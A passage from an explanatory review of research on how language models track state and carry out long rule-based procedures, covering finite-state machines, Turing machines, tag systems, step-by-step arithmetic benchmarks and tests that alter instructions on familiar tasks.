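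The result for the 40-state machine is much easier to interpret, because a guess would be right only one time in 40. A model with a perfect score after 50 steps must have been following the rules, so having many possible states isn't a problem in itself. The result is weaker evidence about memory, because the model only has to remember one word, which is in its own last reply. Going from 2 states to 40 changes the table a lot but adds almost nothing to what the model must remember.

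The rule-finding explanation also depends on the model looking for the state before the action. In the two-state machine, 40 rules mention the current state, but only two mention the current action. A model that started from the action would have only two candidates and would need the state to choose between them. If it chose the wrong one, it may have lost track of the state. Each rule gives the state before the action, which may encourage models to search by state, but the scores don't show that they do.

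Researchers can't settle this from the wrong answers either, because a two-state machine allows only one valid wrong answer at each turn, whatever caused the mistake. Machines with 4 states and 20 actions, or 8 states and 10 actions, would keep the total at 80 while making lucky guesses rarer, and a wrong answer could then show which rule the model had used by mistake. Researchers could also repeat the two relevant rules in each turn of one run, and only the current state in each turn of another. If repeating the rules helped and repeating the state didn't, Samiei and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

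Samiei and colleagues also don't report whether Gemini was thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash thinks by default, but users can turn this off, according to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*. The setting matters because thinking lets a model copy out the candidate rules and compare them before it answers. Otherwise, it has to find one rule among 80 before it writes its first word.

### Two actions in one turn

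Samiei and colleagues also gave models two actions at once on the machine with four states and five actions. They report that performance "degraded completely". With thinking turned on, the models could write down the state after the first action, and they performed much better.

The rules and the number of transitions per action are the same whether the actions arrive together or separately. The main difference is that when they arrive together, the model can't write down the state between them. If the model only had trouble finding the rules, it should get two actions right together about as often as it gets two separate turns right in a row. A model that was right 95 percent of the time on one action would then be right about 90 percent of the time on two. A much larger drop suggests that the model can't easily use a state it hasn't written down.

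The theoretical limits on transformers concern sequences of unlimited length, so they don't predict this failure at two steps. Unlike in the running sum, where a model can look up several words at once, here it can't look up the second transition until it knows the result of the first.

Writing down the state doesn't always help, however. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with 5 to 50 steps, including tracking positions in space and following chains of pointers. Requiring models to write out the state in detail did not improve their results. Their replies already included intermediate reasoning, so the requirement may have added little. The models reached 14.5 percent of their correct answers through reasoning that had gone wrong along the way.

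In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) asked models to write out complete runs of *Mealy machines*, which are finite-state machines that also produce an output at each transition. The prompt contained all the transitions, and the model had to give the output and the next state for every step. These are the percentages of steps and of whole runs that were correct.

| Model | Steps | Whole runs |
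|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, with thinking | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without thinking | 78.6 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with thinking | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7 | 33.2 |

DeepSeek V3.2 got nearly the same share of steps right with and without thinking, but it seems to have failed in different ways, which a single step score would not show. Without thinking, it made errors in more than half of the runs, though many of these runs were partly right. With thinking, almost every run was either completely right or completely wrong. Holzer and colleagues gave zero to any reply that their software couldn't read, so many of the failures with thinking may be due to format or length.

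Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found the same problem in the generation of models before GPT-4 and Llama 3. Those models understood the task and got the first steps right, but often failed after a certain number of steps. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states, especially when they reasoned step by step.

### When each change depends on the last

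The two machines with 80 transitions differ in how their rules are arranged. StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, instead varies how the variables change. It starts with a problem in which some variables get new values and others swap values. Easier versions replace each swap with an addition or a plain new value, or replace every change with a reset to the variable's starting value. The number of variables and the positions of the changes stay the same.

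The benchmark tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when variables were only reset or overwritten. On additions and swaps, they fell to chance level once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

In the overwriting version, a model can find each variable's last new value and ignore everything before it. Current models are good at this kind of search through long text. In the addition version, the model also has to apply every later change to that variable. The comparison suggests that updating the state is harder for these models than finding information, at least in long inputs. A model might also decline to work through thousands of changes, as some models seem to have done in the Tower of Hanoi, and its final answer alone wouldn't show this.

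Smaller models can still have difficulty finding and reading the changes. In tests of models with up to 7 billion parameters, the same sequence was much easier when written in the style of RULER, a long-text benchmark, than when written as changes to named cells in a spreadsheet. The state and the updates were identical, so the wording or layout must have caused the difference.

### One transition at a time

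Lima and colleagues generated 116 random Turing machines with two, four or eight states. Each machine started with 8 to 64 symbols on its tape and stopped after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions. The model carried out one transition per reply. The prompt divided each transition into seven steps, such as finding the current state, looking up the matching rule and replacing the right characters on the tape. The model had to explain each step and then write out the whole tape.

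The rule is easier to find in this task, because a machine with eight states and three possible cell contents (0, 1 or blank) has at most 24 rules, far fewer than 80. But the state is harder to keep track of, because the model may have to copy more than 60 symbols in every reply. Accuracy was lower on longer tapes, though the number of transitions had a larger effect.

The researchers stopped a run at its first error. Their measure of accuracy at transition i is

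A(i) = runs with at least i correct transitions / runs that require at least i transitions

This is the share of runs with no mistakes so far, much like task accuracy in the running-sum test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell below 25 percent at about transition 60. The paper's introduction wrongly describes this as getting a transition right only about 25 percent of the time. If the error rate is constant, 25 percent after 60 transitions means the model gets each one right about 97.7 percent of the time (0.25 to the power 1/60).

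The curve is also based on fewer machines as i increases. Only 44 of the 116 machines run for 60 transitions or more, so 25 percent at that point is about 11 runs. After transition 64, only 22 machines are left. Differences between models at the far end of the curve may therefore reflect only a few runs.

Lima and colleagues ran every machine both with full history, where the model saw all its earlier replies, and with trimmed history, where it saw only the instructions, the rules and the current tape. Models generally did better with full history.

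The results with trimmed history rule out memory as a cause of failure, because the input at transition 60 is like the input at transition 1 with a different tape. The model can't have forgotten a rule or lost its place in a long conversation, so each error must happen within a single transition, and the decline over a run must come mainly from errors adding up. Adding the history improved the results, so a long conversation doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty.

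This result doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues' finding that models did worse when their history contained mistakes, because each run in this experiment stopped at the first error. The history was therefore a growing collection of correct examples, each showing how to find the rule and update the tape. Lima and colleagues suggest that these earlier explanations helped the models, much as extra worked traces did in Sun and colleagues' tests.

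The advantage of full history might disappear if the runs continued after an error. Researchers could test this by putting one wrong tape into an otherwise correct history. They could also add a few fixed examples to the trimmed version, which originally had none. If that raised accuracy to the level of full history, the examples would explain the advantage better than the model's memory of the run.

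Lima and colleagues checked only the final tape in each reply, but they could also use their transcripts to separate errors in finding the rule from errors in updating the tape. The model names its rule before it changes the tape, so a reply with the right rule and the wrong tape would show an execution error in the update.

### Default settings

Lima and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the random seed and left all other settings at their defaults, to test the models as an average user would find them. But the defaults differ between companies.

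OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists "none" as the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Both models reject a temperature setting at any other level. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek V4 Pro thinks at high effort unless the user turns thinking off, and it ignores the temperature setting while thinking. Google doesn't let users turn thinking off in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The token counts in Lima and colleagues' results support this. With trimmed history, prompts are all about the same length, so the ratio of output to input tokens roughly measures how much a model wrote per transition.

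| Model | Thinking by default | Output tokens per input token, trimmed history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 0.44 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best results, and thinking may account for part of its lead over the OpenAI models. But thinking can't explain the whole ranking, because GPT-5.2 with full history did better on long runs than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

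Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 outlasted the newer GPT-5.4 with full history. Default effort doesn't explain this either, since both had thinking off. With trimmed history, the order may have been reversed, since GPT-5.4 used nearly twice as many input tokens, which suggests that it got through about twice as many transitions before failing. With one run per machine and few long machines, chance could explain much of the difference. GPT-5.2 might also have benefited more from its own earlier explanations.

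Gemini and DeepSeek normally drop their thinking from earlier turns in a conversation like this one. The history that helped them was therefore the explanations in their visible replies, not their full reasoning.

### Tag systems

*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents TMBench, or Turing Machine Bench. The benchmark uses *tag systems*, which are simpler than Turing machines but can compute everything a Turing machine can. A tag system has a row of symbols and one rule for each symbol. At every step, the model reads the first symbol, adds the string specified by that symbol's rule to the end of the row, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front.

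In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the row starts as B A E E C, and each step deletes the first two symbols. The rule for B is to add D to the end, so the next row is E E C D. The rule for E is also to add D, which gives C D D.

The main test has 100 systems with five symbols each. After seeing one worked example, the model writes out up to 30 steps in a single reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94 percent of the runs without error, ahead of Grok 3 at 86 percent and DeepSeek-V3 at 82 percent. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Wu and colleagues describe Gemini's score as a sign of strong "instruction-following capabilities", although the test mostly measures whether a model can keep applying five short rules and copy the row correctly.

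Gemini's 94 percent implies about 99.8 percent accuracy per step, compared with about 97.7 percent in Lima and colleagues' experiment. The tag systems have fewer rules, and a single symbol determines which one applies. The prompt also contains an example, unlike Lima and colleagues' prompt. Lima and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, though Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both studies.

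Some of TMBench's lower scores may result from the output limit, which Wu and colleagues set at 16,384 tokens for most models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, completed 45 percent of the runs, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 82 percent. Qwen3-32B completed 7 percent, with an average step accuracy of 10.5 percent. If its failures came from occasional errors, it would have gotten many early steps right in those runs, and its step accuracy should be much higher than its completion rate. It seems to have produced almost nothing correct in most of its failures, perhaps because its reasoning used up the available tokens.

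Wu and colleagues also picked ten systems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro continue each one for up to 1,000 steps. Its first errors came between step 16 and step 683, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this kind inevitably fail as the number of steps grows. A constant error rate would produce a similarly wide spread. However, the million-move Tower of Hanoi run shows that failure at a particular length isn't inevitable.

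Wu and colleagues also varied how many symbols the system deletes at each step. Gemini's results stayed about the same for two to nine symbols, declined from ten onwards, and approached zero beyond 15. Finding the rule should be no harder when more symbols are deleted, because the model still finds it by reading the first symbol. But the model has to count off more symbols before it writes the next row, and the rows probably have to be longer to keep the system from stopping at once. Gemini therefore seems to have trouble updating the state here, unlike in the comparison of the two 80-transition machines.

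## Long arithmetic procedures: checking every step

When a model writes a wrong row in a tag system, it may have used the wrong rule or miscounted the symbols, and the row often doesn't show which. A wrong number in an arithmetic procedure can show more. If a step calls for 2 × 9 and the model writes 11, it probably added instead of multiplying. If it writes 12 and an earlier step produced a 6, it probably multiplied 2 by that 6 instead of by 9.

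In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues used this idea to check long procedures step by step. They generated arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts with two inputs, S1 and S2, and every step applies one operation to two earlier values. Here is a five-step example from the paper, with inputs of 6 and 3.

| Step | Instruction | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
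| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 6 / 3 = 2 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 18 − 6 = 12 |

The procedure ends by returning S7, so the answer is 12.

The *look-back* setting limits which earlier values a step can use. With a look-back of 1, each step uses the value just before it, while a look-back of 7 allows any of the last seven. The example has a look-back of 3 because step 5 computes S7 using S4, which is three places earlier. The inputs seem to stay available regardless of the look-back, since one printed procedure has a look-back of 2 but computes S7 from S5 and the input S2.

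The benchmark has 55 datasets, each with 100 procedures at each of ten lengths, which makes 55,000 examples. The inputs are whole numbers or decimals between 0 and 100. Procedures with a look-back of 1 either repeat a single operation or mix all four, while those with a longer look-back always mix them.

Panda and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion. The models had to show each step and put the final answer between tags. A reply counted as correct if its first tagged answer matched the true value after rounding to three decimal places. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on 5-step procedures to 20 percent on 95-step ones.

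### Keeping the large numbers

Gu and colleagues removed difficult arithmetic from CRUXEval before they tested any models. Panda and colleagues kept it, including procedures that divide by zero or produce numbers too large for the computer to store, and measured its effect afterwards. Readers can therefore see how much the hard cases matter, whereas with a filter they have to trust that the researchers chose the right cut-off.

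Excluding the procedures that contained infinite or undefined values changed each model's accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points. Those procedures made up only about 6 percent of the examples for most models, too few to explain a fall of 43 points.

Large finite numbers had a much bigger effect. The table gives accuracy for 13 of the models, with the procedures grouped by length and by the largest value they produce along the way.

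| Largest value | 5–15 steps | 25–45 steps | 55–75 steps | 85–95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 35.5% | 33.6% |
| 100 to 10⁴ | 54.7% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| 10⁴ to 10⁷ | 40.1% | 20.8% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| 10⁷ to 10¹³ | 32.2% | 17.7% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| 10¹³ to 10³¹ | 18.9% | 14.3% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| 10³¹ or more | – | 6.9% | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Accuracy still fell by 26 points among procedures whose values all stayed below 100, so huge numbers can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out difficult arithmetic, because a small number can still have many digits. For example, 13 divided by 7 is 1.857142...

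The mix of procedures in each row also changes with length. Adding a number between 10 and 100 at each step gives a total in the hundreds after a few steps and usually in the thousands after 95. Long procedures in the second row therefore probably include many that only add, which may be why they have higher accuracy than those in the first row, despite their larger numbers. A cleaner comparison would vary the length while keeping the operation and the number of digits constant.

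Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The instruction "S4 = S3 × S2" is no harder to understand than "S4 = S3 + S2", so most of this gap presumably comes from the calculation. The median answer to a multiplication-only procedure has 32 digits, and a reply with only the first ten correct counts as wrong.

Addition may also have been too easy. The largest answer in the addition-only procedures was about 9,560, just under the 9,600 that results from starting at 100 and adding 100 at each of 95 steps. This suggests every step adds the second input to the running total. If so, a model could skip the procedure and compute S1 + 95 × S2. The prompt forbids this ("Do not reinterpret or optimize steps"), but a model that broke the rule would still get the right answer.

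Large numbers can cause errors even when there is only one step. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. For every model without a code tool, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer. Many wrong answers fitted one of two patterns. Either the model had shifted one number sideways before adding, or it had carried incorrectly where a column summed to 9 or 10. Together these patterns accounted for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's.

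The carrying errors were largely consistent with a constant, independent risk at each such column. These are clearly execution errors, since the question asks only for a sum. They are probably rarer in newer models. In *Sketchpad* (2026), the strongest of ten existing models answered 217 of 220 long-arithmetic problems correctly.

### Checking against the model's own values

Panda and colleagues also checked the working in the models' replies. They took the first value the model wrote for each variable and checked whether it followed from the model's own earlier values, as with step accuracy in the running-sum test. Suppose a model computes S5 as 3 instead of 2, then S6 as 27 and S7 as 21. Only S5 counts as a mistake, because the other two values are correct given what the model had already written.

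The main measure is the share of steps before the first mistake. In this example it is two out of five, or 40 percent.

The average share fell from 88.8 percent on 5-step procedures to 28.4 percent on 95-step procedures. This is less of a collapse than it seems, because 28.4 percent of 95 is 27 steps. The models got much further into the long procedures than the short ones allowed. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the expected share for a procedure of n steps is

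(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

With p = 0.96, this gives 88.6 percent for 5 steps and 24.7 percent for 95, close to the reported figures. A constant risk of about 4 percent per step could therefore produce most of the decline.

But the average combines strong and weak models, and a mixture of error rates should produce a higher share at 95 steps than a single rate would. The observed share is only slightly higher, so steps may have been somewhat harder in long procedures, as Zhao found in other tasks, perhaps because the numbers were larger.

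The result also depends on how close a value must be to count as correct. Panda and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.1 percent, or one unit in the last digit written. When they allowed 1 percent, the share marked correct rose from 51.7 to 85.1 percent for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, but only from 42.2 to 42.7 percent for Sarvam-30B. Many of Magistral's errors were therefore small approximations, while Sarvam's were mostly larger mistakes or missing steps. The prompt told models to "maintain exact intermediate state", so an approximation could be a failure to follow that instruction or an inaccurate calculation.

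### Sorting the first mistakes

The researchers classified the first mistake in each reply by comparing the wrong value with the results of other calculations. The table shows this for step 4 of the example, where the model should multiply 2 by 9. The percentages are shares of first mistakes in mixed-operation procedures with a look-back of 1 and of 7.

| First mistake | Example | Look-back 1 | Look-back 7 | What it suggests |
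|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 16 | 64.7% | 63.2% | Execution |
| Wrong operand (a wrong input to the operation) | 12, from 2 × 6 | 14.8% | 23.6% | Mostly execution |
| Wrong operation | 11, from 2 + 9 | 6.2% | 2.2% | Ambiguous |
| Skipped step | No value for S6, but one for S7 | 7.6% | 6.7% | Ambiguous |
| Working ends early | No further values | 3.6% | 3.4% | Ambiguous |

The remaining mistakes were swapped operands, such as computing 6 − 18 instead of 18 − 6 in step 5.

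Arithmetic errors were the largest group, and they are the clearest evidence of failures in execution rather than instruction following. A model that writes 2 × 9 = 16 has chosen the right operation and values but miscalculated the product.

Wrong-operand errors also suggest a failure of execution, because the model has to retrieve a value it produced earlier. They became more common when the look-back went from 1 to 2, then stayed between 22 and 26 percent of first mistakes up to a look-back of 7. Having to choose among several recent values seems to matter more than how far back the right one is, because the errors should have kept becoming more common if distance were the main difficulty.

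The text around a wrong value could show whether the model misread the instruction. A model that writes "S6 = S5 × S3 = 2 × 6" has copied the instruction correctly but retrieved the wrong value for S3. If it writes "S6 = S5 × S4 = 2 × 6", it has changed the instruction by replacing S3 with S4. The step check can't distinguish these replies because it compares only the numbers.

State-tracking errors, such as using the wrong variable, rose from 22.5 percent of first mistakes on 5-step procedures to 36.3 percent on 95-step procedures. Part of this rise may be accidental, because a wrong result counts as a wrong-operand error if other available values would have produced it. Step 3 has four earlier values, which make 6 pairs, while step 31 has 32, which make 496 pairs. If the check considers all of these pairs, an ordinary arithmetic error is more likely to match one by chance in a long procedure.

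There is independent evidence that retrieval gets worse as tasks get longer. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on seven tasks and found that one or two kinds of error accounted for most of the failures in each task. In a task with 50 actions by named people, 78.6 percent of errors came from recalling the wrong name. The main kinds of error increased as the tasks grew longer, while the others changed much less.

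Li and colleagues could often restore the correct word by switching off a single *attention head*, a component that moves information between parts of the text. The model therefore had the information it needed, so the error looks more like a failure of retrieval than a misunderstanding of the task.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* separates arithmetic from state tracking more directly. In its MD5 test, one copy of gpt-oss-120b carries four numbers through 196 tool calls. In one version, other copies of the model do the calculations. Correcting every calculation did not rescue a run in which the first copy had passed on a wrong number. This kind of error caused most of the failures in full runs. Arithmetic was a smaller problem than in the test by Panda and colleagues, but the MD5 system also took a majority vote on each calculation.

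Skipped steps are harder to interpret because the model may have lost track of which step it was on, treated the step as unnecessary, or done the calculation without writing it down. In the printed procedure with a look-back of 2, for example, S6 is unnecessary because no later step uses it. A model that skips S6 has not followed the prompt but can still get the correct answer. Longer look-backs can leave more values unused, so they may make retrieval harder while reducing the number of steps that affect the answer.

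In seven long MD5 runs, the model jumped from round 39 straight to round 48. None of the successful runs did this. A model that loses its place at random shouldn't keep skipping the same eight rounds, so something about the structure of the procedure probably prompted the jump. The model may have consistently misunderstood where the next part begins or lost track of the round number in the same way each time.

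### Replies without an answer

Replies with no tagged answer made up 28.8 percent of failures on 5-step procedures and 43.1 percent on 95-step procedures. The overall failure rate also rose, from 37 to 80 percent, so the share of all replies without a tagged answer went from about 11 to about 34 percent. More than half of the fall in accuracy therefore came from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

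This matters because a missing answer is weak evidence for either explanation. The model may have ignored the required format, got stuck repeating itself, or reached the output limit. Panda and colleagues set that limit at 32,768 tokens, but they reran the runs that reached it without a correct answer, allowing as much text as the model could handle. A short limit is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

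The researchers set the temperature to zero, which may have caused some of the missing answers. Qwen's documentation warns against this setting for Qwen3 models in thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions". Two of the 15 models were Qwen3 models, and their rates of usable answers fell by 4.4 and 16.6 points between the shortest and longest procedures, less than the average of about 24. Repetition in those two models can't account for most of the missing answers, though other models may have had the same problem.

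The prompt was also at fault, because its instructions required the models to show every intermediate step but also required the output to contain only the tagged answer. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are ambiguous. The strongest model overall, gpt-oss-120b, showed intermediate values in only 15.5 percent of its replies, possibly because it was following the second rule.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators and counted replies that were cut off or badly formatted as "protocol failures", separate from errors in calculation. When the model GLM-4.5-Air had to solve each expression in one reply, only 11 of its 352 failures were protocol failures. This category does not distinguish replies that ran out of space from those that disregarded the format.

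Excluding runs that produce no answer can also make a model look much more reliable. On one provider's servers, gpt-oss-120b got the right MD5 result in 21 of the 34 runs it completed, or 62 percent. Another 71 runs produced no result, and counting them as failures would lower the figure to 20 percent. Some of those 71 were aborted during development, so the fair figure lies between the two.

### How far to trust the written steps

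A model's written steps may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In an example from Panda and colleagues, Mistral-7B received the inputs 8 and 7 and immediately answered 12. It then worked through every step correctly, reached 8, and repeated that the answer was 12. Checking the steps would reveal no mistake, although the final answer is wrong.

This reply is an extreme example of a common problem. When Sarvam-30B got every visible step right, its first answer was correct only 45.1 percent of the time. In the remaining replies, it gave either a wrong answer or no usable one. Final-answer scoring would count those replies as failures, even though the model had written out every step correctly.

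In 18.4 percent of Magistral Small's replies with visible working, the first answer was correct even though at least one step was wrong. Some of these wrong steps may have been small approximations that disappeared in rounding, first attempts that the model later corrected, or calculations whose results no later step used.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models on artificial word problems whose working a program can check, using only examples with valid working. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of those with invalid working had no arithmetic errors but did not use the quantities the problem required.

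A check that compares only values can miss this kind of error. In the five-step example, S6 is 2 × 9 = 18, but the two inputs also multiply to 18. A model that multiplied the inputs instead would pass the check used by Panda and colleagues. The check used by Puduppully and colleagues also compares the names of the quantities, so it would find the mistake.

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on working taken from unrelated problems. These models still correctly answered about 82 percent of problems of the lengths seen in training, mostly the short ones, even though they never wrote valid working. Large commercial models learn in a very different way, so these percentages don't carry over to them. But the experiment shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the written steps produced it.

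Counting the steps in a reply is even less informative than checking them. Of the replies that Panda and colleagues labelled as having the right number of steps, 8.8 percent gave values for fewer than half of the steps. Some models had just copied out the instructions. Of the replies labelled as too short, 6.7 percent contained every value. The researchers read a sample of 150 replies themselves and found that the label was right in 132.

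The study included no commercial frontier models, and the researchers had stored only part of the output from its two largest models. The stored output from one of these, DeepSeek-V3.2, suggests that length was not its main problem. It got every step right in 99.3 percent of its replies on procedures with a look-back of 1, inputs between 0 and 1, and either addition or mixed operations. These procedures average 50 steps, which implies about one mistake in 7,000 steps. It gave the correct answer in 96.8 percent of these replies, compared with 56.6 percent across the whole benchmark.

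Every dataset has the same mix of lengths, so length alone can't explain that difference. The other datasets have larger inputs, longer look-backs, or procedures that use only subtraction, multiplication or division. For DeepSeek-V3.2, what each step required seems to have mattered more than the number of steps.

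## Changed instructions on familiar tasks

The tests described so far mostly keep the instructions fixed and make the work longer or harder. Researchers can instead take a task that a model already does well, change what the instruction asks for, and see whether the answer changes too. Since the model already does the original task well, a wrong answer is less likely to be due to a lack of skill.

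### Asking for twice the answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models the same questions under two instructions: a standard one to give the usual answer, and a non-standard one to give something that conflicts with that answer.

| Task | Standard instruction | Non-standard instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option |
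| Sentiment | Label the text positive or negative | Give the opposite label |
| Arithmetic word problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

Suppose the question is how many pens there are in 4 boxes of 6. The usual answer is 24, so a model told to give twice the answer should write 48. If it writes 46, it probably made a mistake in doubling. If it writes 20, it probably added 4 and 6 and doubled the result, so it followed the new instruction but got the problem wrong. If it writes 24, it solved the problem but didn't double the answer. A random mistake would rarely produce exactly 24, so the usual answer is stronger evidence than other wrong answers that the model didn't follow the instruction.

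Farajidizaji and Raina measure this with the *Instruction-Following Failure Rate*, or IFFR:

IFFR = questions answered with the usual answer under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the standard instruction

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under the standard instruction, and gives the same answer to 20 of those 80 under the non-standard one, its IFFR is 25 percent. The 20 questions it got wrong under the standard instruction don't count.

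The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, with thinking turned off, on three datasets for each of three tasks. The table gives the IFFR, averaged over three wordings of each instruction, for five of the nine datasets: RACE-Middle and ARC-Challenge (multiple choice), FinancialPhraseBank (sentiment), and MAWPS and MultiArith (arithmetic).

| Parameters | RACE-Middle | ARC-Challenge | FinancialPhraseBank | MAWPS | MultiArith |
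|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 97.7% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 94.1% | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 25.2% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 57.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest model labelled 93.4 percent of the financial sentences correctly. When told to give the opposite label, it still gave the true label for nearly all of them. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that doing a task and following an instruction are separate abilities. Their evidence is strong for small models on multiple-choice and sentiment tasks.

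The arithmetic results are less clear. The two smallest models solved only about 16 and 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems, so their rates are based on very few questions. The largest model solved 97 percent of the problems but returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

### Other reasons for a high or low rate

A low IFFR doesn't always mean that a model complied. A model that picked options at random would choose the correct one a quarter of the time, for an IFFR of 25 percent, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model's score on RACE-Middle. For sentiment, guessing would give 50 percent. In arithmetic, writing 46 lowers the rate as much as writing 48 does.

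A high IFFR can also come from a failure of execution. Doubling adds a step, and the prompt included the instruction "Return only the final answer and do not explain," so a model had to find 24 and double it before writing its first digit. Models also struggled when Samiei and colleagues gave them two actions at once. A model might therefore understand that it should double the answer but get only as far as 24. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measures don't show why a model fails.

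The 9-billion model's IFFR on FinancialPhraseBank has a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings, so the highest and lowest rates must be at least 82 points apart. One wording is an instruction to classify the text, "then return the opposite sentiment", while another is an instruction not to output the correct label. Both require the same reversal, so an inability to reverse a label can't explain such a large difference, which probably comes from how the model interprets each wording.

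### Changing the format of the answer

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, made a much smaller change. They gave 20 instruct models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and labelled the four options with letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. They told the models to reply with only the label and counted any other reply as wrong. Average accuracy was 63.1 percent with numbers, 42.2 percent with letters and 32.6 percent with Roman numerals.

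The questions were the same each time, so the models' knowledge can't explain the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, Lim and Lim also counted how many replies used a permitted label. On average, 98.8 percent did with numbers, 51.2 percent with letters and 44.1 percent with Roman numerals. Many models wrote a number even when the prompt asked for a letter.

One of the Llama 8B models scored 8.4 percent when it had to answer with letters, but only 15 percent of its replies were permitted letters, so more than half of the permitted replies were correct. When it had to answer with numbers, nearly all its replies were permitted and 39.4 percent were correct. The questions it answered with a permitted letter may have been easier than average, but most of its lost marks clearly came from the format.

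In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that followed the instruction would have to guess and should score about 25 percent on MMLU. The models averaged 23.3 percent with numbers as labels, 13.9 percent with letters and 13.0 percent with Roman numerals. Deleting the text keeps knowledge from affecting the score, but it also makes the instruction strange, and a model that sensibly pointed out the missing options would lose marks.

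Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't significantly improve accuracy or the share of replies that were permitted labels. But the results may overstate the problem for current models, because Lim and Lim tested only open models, compressed them to 4 bits per weight, and gave no credit for replies such as "A. Bladder", even though the chosen option is obvious.

### Scoring compliance by itself

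*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark that scores whether a model obeyed a list of added constraints, separately from how well it did the main task. Its 4,000 prompts are requests for short business texts, such as a marketing email for a savings account. Each prompt includes 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21.

Programs check the constraints on format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judges the constraints on meaning. It agreed with two human annotators at 0.82 and 0.83, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.94.

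All seven models kept their sentences short in over 99 percent of replies. They differed much more when told to organise the text into lists with dashes. Llama 3.3 70B did so 98.6 percent of the time, Qwen3 8B 33.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1 8B 7.0 percent. A single compliance score would hide these differences. Compliance dropped in nearly all the models when a prompt had more than 15 constraints. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on those near the end.

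Execution still affects these scores. One constraint requires a readability score between 70 and 80, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. The models met it in 42 to 81 percent of replies. A model can interpret this target correctly and still miss it, because it can't easily count syllables while it writes. Some constraints also interfere with each other. Most models were less likely to reach the readability target when they also had to use particular keywords.

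### Checking that the model understood the change

A model may fail an altered task because it did not understand the change. To test for this, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced the *counterfactual comprehension check* in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed a basic assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks and added a much simpler question whose answer depends on the same change. (They are not the group behind the tag-system benchmark.)

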